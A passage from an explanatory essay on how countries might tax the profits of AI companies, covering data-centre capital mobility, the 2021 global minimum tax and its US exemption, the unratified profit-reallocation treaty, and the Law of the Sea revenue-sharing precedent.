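It is much harder for one country acting alone to tax the capital itself. Suppose a data centre's profit is taxed at 15% abroad and 30% at home. An investor who earns 10% before tax abroad keeps 8.5%, and a data centre at home would have to earn 12.1% before tax to match that. Some could, because of cheap electricity or nearby customers, but the rest would go elsewhere. Taxing resident shareholders instead of data centres avoids this problem until the shareholders move, but it raises little in countries whose residents own few AI shares.

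Governments that tax foreign technology companies also risk retaliation. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A tax on AI services would affect many of the same American companies.

### What an international agreement would need

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement works even if some countries don't cooperate. If a company makes a $1 billion profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing $100 million. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if that country refuses, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little from keeping its rate at 5%.

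Dozens of countries have introduced the tax, but the United States rejected the agreement in January 2025. A year later, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes they collect on profits earned outside their borders. They can still collect top-up taxes on profits earned within their borders, and the United States has minimum taxes of its own. But the exemption applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose profits an agreement on AGI would most need to cover.

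The minimum tax also excludes some profit, in proportion to a company's payroll and physical assets. The exclusion for assets will eventually be 5% of their value, so a company with $100 billion of data centres in a low-tax country could earn $5 billion there without owing the minimum tax on it. The rule was designed to protect investment in real businesses but not empty offices in tax havens, but for AI companies it would protect the capital that replaces workers.

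A second part of the 2021 agreement would have given customers' countries more of the tax base. The countries where the largest multinationals made their sales would have shared the right to tax a quarter of those companies' profit above 10% of revenue. For a company with $200 billion in revenue and $60 billion in profit, that quarter would have been $10 billion, and a country with 2% of the company's sales could have taxed $200 million of it. This part needed a treaty ratified by the United States, and it never came into force.

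Countries could instead share the money directly. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries that extract oil or minerals from the seabed more than 200 nautical miles offshore to share part of the proceeds. They pay nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% of the value of what it produces, rising to 7% by the twelfth year. Governments agreed to this before production there began, as supporters of early commitment would recommend. No country has had to pay, so the promise remains untested. In 1994 governments weakened the convention's separate rules on deep-sea mining before any commercial mining had begun, and the United States still did not join.

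An agreement on AGI would have to specify which income counts, how to measure where people use AI, and how to divide the money. It would also need a way to collect from companies whose home country refused to take part. The minimum tax had one, until governments gave much of it up for American companies. Other countries have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. That advantage may not last, because AGI could help the United States and China develop replacements.
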